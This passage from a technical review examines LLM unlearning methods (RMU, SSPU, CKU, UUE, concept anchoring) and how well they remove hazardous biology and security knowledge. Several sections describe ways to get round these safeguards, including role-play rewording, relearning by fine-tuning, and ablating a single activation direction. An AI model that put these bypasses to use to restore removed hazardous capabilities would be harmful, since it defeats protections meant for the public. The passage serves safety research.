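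Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give a theoretical reason for the effect. Moving activations towards the random target lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it produces wrong or meaningless answers. They also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. A fixed target length can be large relative to one layer's activations and small relative to another's, and Li and colleagues needed very different values of c, 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two models. Dang and colleagues' variant makes the target's length a multiple of the original activation's length, which let the method work at most layers.

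*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that after a model is trained to push its representations of all text on a topic towards one vector, a single harmless word from that topic can make it misbehave on an otherwise ordinary question. We would expect this if the model has learned to react to the topic's vocabulary.

### Choosing the directions with a sparse autoencoder

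RMU's target has no particular relation to the topic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use SAE features to choose both where the activations should go and which weight changes to allow. Their method, SSPU, begins by scoring each latent j on both sets of text:

forget scoreⱼ = average over examples of Σₜ zⱼ(t)², and likewise for the retain score

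where zⱼ(t) is the latent's strength at token t. SSPU computes the ratio of the two scores, discards latents whose ratio falls below a chosen percentile, and takes the K with the highest forget scores as the *relevant* features. The K latents with the lowest forget scores of all become the *irrelevant* features. The decoder directions of each group span a subspace, with perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of U_rel and U_irr.

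The loss then has three terms. The forget term pushes activations on the unwanted topic towards a random vector projected onto the irrelevant subspace. The retain term is the same anchor as in RMU. The third term penalises the part of the weight change outside the relevant subspace:

λ‖(I − U_rel U_relᵀ)(W − W₀)‖²

This penalty has the same form as CGR's confine term, but it acts on the input side of the update instead of the output side. SSPU trains matrices that map residual-stream vectors to longer vectors inside the feed-forward block. The SAE's directions belong to the residual stream, so they can only limit which inputs the update responds to. An update that obeyed this limit exactly would have no effect on inputs without a component in the relevant subspace, but SSPU doesn't guarantee this because the penalty is soft.

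The target is also less separate from the topic than Wang and colleagues describe. They call the irrelevant subspace orthogonal to all the relevant directions, but they make the vectors in each set perpendicular only to one another, not to those in the other set. For example, if the relevant direction is (1, 0) and the irrelevant one is (0.6, 0.8), a target of length 1 along the irrelevant direction still has a component of 0.6 along the relevant one. They used 1,024 features in a model whose activations have 2,304 entries. If each set has 1,024 vectors and the two subspaces are unrelated, a vector in one would have, on average, 44% of its squared length in the other.

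Wang and colleagues tested SSPU on Gemma-2-2B-it by removing knowledge of computer security. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, the data it should unlearn, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version of this. Feature steering leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts one security-related feature while the model runs. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

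| Method | WMDP security | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 0.8% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 52.4% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| Feature steering | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

The clearest result is that gradient ascent, NPO and steering badly damaged the model's mathematics, which has little to do with computer security. SSPU's advantage over RMU is much less certain. The original model scored only 12.6 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little to remove. RMU ended about two points above 25% and SSPU about one point below it, and guessing alone could produce such scores. SSPU scored an average of 1.1 points higher than RMU on the three other tests. When Wang and colleagues reworded the questions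 as role-play, stories or hypothetical cases, accuracy returned to between 33% and 42% with feature steering but stayed at 25% or below with SSPU.

### Locking weights or directions during removal

A method can also block some changes outright instead of anchoring activations on a retain set. CKU, the method in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), freezes individual weights. It runs the model on general instructions and scores each feed-forward weight by |w · ∂L/∂w|, an estimate of how much the loss on those instructions would change if the weight were removed. CKU then freezes the highest-scoring 80% in each layer it trains and applies gradient ascent to harmful answers. The unlearning loss is max(0, λ + ℓ), where ℓ is the log-probability of those answers, so training stops once ℓ has fallen below −λ.

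Training can still change a layer's output when some of its weights are frozen. If an output is 3h₁ + 0.5h₂ and only the 3 is frozen, training can change the 0.5, which changes the output for every input with a nonzero h₂. CKU therefore relies on the 20% of weights it leaves unfrozen mattering little to useful knowledge.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CKU changed average accuracy over five general tests from 57.54% to 57.51%. The five competing defences scored between 56.9% and 57.5%, so these tests hardly distinguish them. CKU made most attacks much less successful, with one kind of automatically written prompt falling from 20.8% to 6.5%, but another attack still succeeded 71% of the time, down from 92%. Choosing the locked weights by score rather than at random made little difference. With a random 80% locked, accuracy was 57.4% instead of 57.9%, and attack success was 2.2% instead of 1.2%, which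 is consistent with nine successes instead of five on a set of 417 prompts.

These results don't show that CKU removed any knowledge. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. This test could count a meaningless answer as harmful, or a dangerous answer as safe because it opened with an apology. A model can also become less likely to give harmful answers while retaining all the knowledge in them.

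A null-space projector gives a firmer constraint. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, insert a square matrix after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. It starts as the identity, and their method, UUE, changes it by an update E that must satisfy E = EN, where N projects onto directions that activations on the retain set barely use. If H_R holds those activations and γ is the eigenvalue threshold, the disturbance at that layer is at most

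‖EH_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖

For the forget set, UUE first finds a small change to each activation that makes the original answer more likely. It then moves the activation towards the exact opposite of the result. This is a least-squares problem, so UUE can compute the update directly from a formula.

The same projector limits what can be removed. For activations H_F on the unwanted topic, EH_F = ENH_F, so UUE can act only on the part of them that retained text doesn't use. If there is no such part, no permitted update has any effect on them.

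On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.5% to 37.0% but also lowered MMLU from 60.8% to 48.7%, so the projection didn't protect everything. UUE's reported advantage over RMU depends on an unusually weak baseline. RMU scored 40.9% on biology and 42.4% on MMLU in the UUE experiments, but Li and colleagues reported 31.2% and 57.1% for it, both better than UUE's results. On Yi-34B, UUE lowered MMLU by only 1.6 points, but the biology score was still 45.2%.

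### Giving a concept its own direction in advance

All these methods start from a trained model, in which the unwanted topic may share directions with everything else. Training could instead give a concept its own direction from the start. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using very small autoencoders that compress and rebuild colours. Each colour becomes a unit vector z with four or five entries.

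They reserved the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red so that red could be deleted later. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labelled red. For these, the loss includes 1 − z·v, which is zero when the example's vector z lies exactly along v. A second term spreads all the vectors apart by penalising (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ for every pair. Because the power is so high, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the loss, while a pair at 0.9 adds almost nothing.

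Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. The first subtracts the component along v while the model runs, without changing the weights. This raised the squared error for pure red from zero to 0.284, close to the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering middle grey. The errors for the other six colours they list stayed at zero.

The second way sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the reserved entry. In the same network, this destroyed cyan as well as red. The network had placed cyan, red's opposite, on the same axis with the opposite sign, so the entry carried both colours. In a second set of networks, extra terms pushed all examples away from the reserved direction, leaving it to the labelled red ones. Deleting the entry in the selected network then raised red's error to 0.343 and left cyan intact. A random colour would give an average error of 0.333,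 so this network had apparently lost red completely.

Deletion was less reliable than subtraction. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks of each kind and measured how well a colour's similarity to red explained its error. The average R² was 0.95 for subtraction and 0.86 for deletion, and results varied much more for deletion. The errors above come from the most selective of the best networks.

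The step from seven colours to a language model is very large. Someone would have to choose the concepts before training and label examples of them, and topics in text have much vaguer boundaries than colours. Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tested the method on transformers, where information might bypass the reserved direction through the residual stream, or with directions reserved for many concepts at once. They also note that the tidy layout could help an attacker, because inputs about a deleted concept may produce unusually short vectors before the network rescales them, which would reveal what is missing.

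### What happens to neighbouring knowledge

Overall MMLU accuracy is a poor test of precision, because most of its questions have little to do with the removed topic. Li and colleagues also reported accuracy on four MMLU subjects separately. Each cell gives accuracy before and after RMU.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1% / 63.2% | 88.9% / 84.0% | 82.6% / 81.3% |
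| Virology | 52.4% / 25.9% | 57.2% / 22.3% | 50.0% / 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% / 49.0% | 63.0% / 57.0% | 64.0% / 67.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% / 45.0% | 84.0% / 46.0% | 80.0% / 58.0% |

RMU mostly preserved general biology and computer science knowledge, but two of the three models fell to about chance on virology. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and Li and colleagues say that RMU removed too much. Virology and computer security together make up fewer than 300 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so Zephyr's losses on them lowered its overall score by less than half a point.

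Removing other subjects from Zephyr gave equally uneven results. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, three quarters of the way to the level expected from guessing. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics by only 4.4 points. Removing physics lowered accuracy on mathematics by 5.4 points, more than half of the model's small margin over guessing.

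Part of the cause is that Wikipedia text contains little that distinguishes basic virology from its dangerous applications. Li and colleagues had collected a retain set of harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better without it because training on such similar text retaught the model some of the removed knowledge. The two terms of the loss also conflict more as the texts become more alike. If a harmless passage and a hazardous one have nearly the same activation, the forget term pushes it towards c·u while the retain term keeps it where it was, and no weight change in a single layer can do both.

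SAE features don't obviously separate capabilities more precisely. SSPU's 20 most relevant features for computer security include ones for national security, safety measures in general, and technology across various sectors. The reported tests don't include MMLU's computer security questions, where damage from choosing such broad features would be easiest to see.

A model can also seem safer because imprecise removal has made it less capable. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of harmful requests in six scientific fields, included a model treated with RMU for biology and chemistry. The model gave slightly fewer harmful answers, but mainly because it had become worse at biology, and it was no safer in other fields. For knowledge with both defensive and offensive uses, Li and colleagues suggest offering the treated model to the public and the original to approved researchers.

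### Is the capability gone or only hidden?

A low score shows that the model doesn't produce the knowledge when asked. Li and colleagues looked for it inside the model by training linear classifiers to read the correct answers from the activations at every layer, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that bypass refusals also failed on Yi-34B after RMU, though it used just one question from each field.

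But both tests use the model's current activations, which RMU has disrupted, so they can't show what knowledge remains in the weights. RMU trains only three layers, so the later layers keep whatever knowledge their weights contained, and restoring usable inputs to them might be enough to bring it back. When Li and colleagues trained a treated model further on text about computer security, its score recovered. They say that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and that it doesn't address this kind of retraining when a model's weights are public.

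*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) later reported similar results from tests of three unlearning methods, RMU, ELM and its own K-FADE, on Zephyr-7B. After brief further training, the model regained nearly all of its WMDP biology performance. K-FADE resisted this recovery best when the training used general Wikipedia text, but not when it used documents related to the topic.

Training on the removed topic could teach the model the knowledge again, so a better test is to retrain it on some of the removed facts and then ask about others. If the two groups of facts are independent, the model can recover the second group only if it had kept them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation of this kind by Deeb and Roger, in which recovery exceeded 88% for leading methods. This is the strongest evidence that attempts at removal often leave the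 knowledge in place.

Some of the knowledge can return without any training. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that removing a single direction from the activations substantially raised the WMDP biology score of a model treated with RMU. Doing the same to a model treated with NPO closed 64% of the gap to the original model's score. Removing random directions had no significant effect and MMLU scores stayed flat, so this wasn't a general improvement. Two of the other methods showed no confirmed recovery; they may have erased more of the knowledge or hidden it differently. UUE doesn't erase the knowledge, because its changes sit in separate matrices and deleting those restores the original model exactly.

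Widening the forget set doesn't fully remove harmful capabilities either. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reverses the usual design by making a model forget everything outside one field. Further training on 400 ordinary instruction-following examples raised the attack success rate to about 40%, and the paper concludes that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

Two newer methods try to change this. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) filters each update through two masks. One protects weights that matter for general knowledge, much as CKU does, and the other blocks changes that would only add something to suppress the harmful output. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares its method with gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to say it doesn't know, using TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors.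 Models treated with any of the three older methods quickly recovered the removed facts. The new method slowed recovery, but not as much as retraining a model without those facts.

That comparison with a retrained model is important because a model that has become worse at learning anything will also be slow to relearn the removed topic. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that treated models with similarly low rates of relearning could differ greatly in their ability to learn new tasks. A fair test therefore also has to measure how quickly the model learns something unrelated.

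How much a removed capability's return matters depends on who controls the weights. Anyone can train a model whose weights are public, so none of the removals above would hold against a determined user. A company that keeps its model private can repeat the removal after each round of fine-tuning. According to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, this takes little compute because the company can add the same weight update again. The company may have to do this even after fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks, which can also undo a removal.
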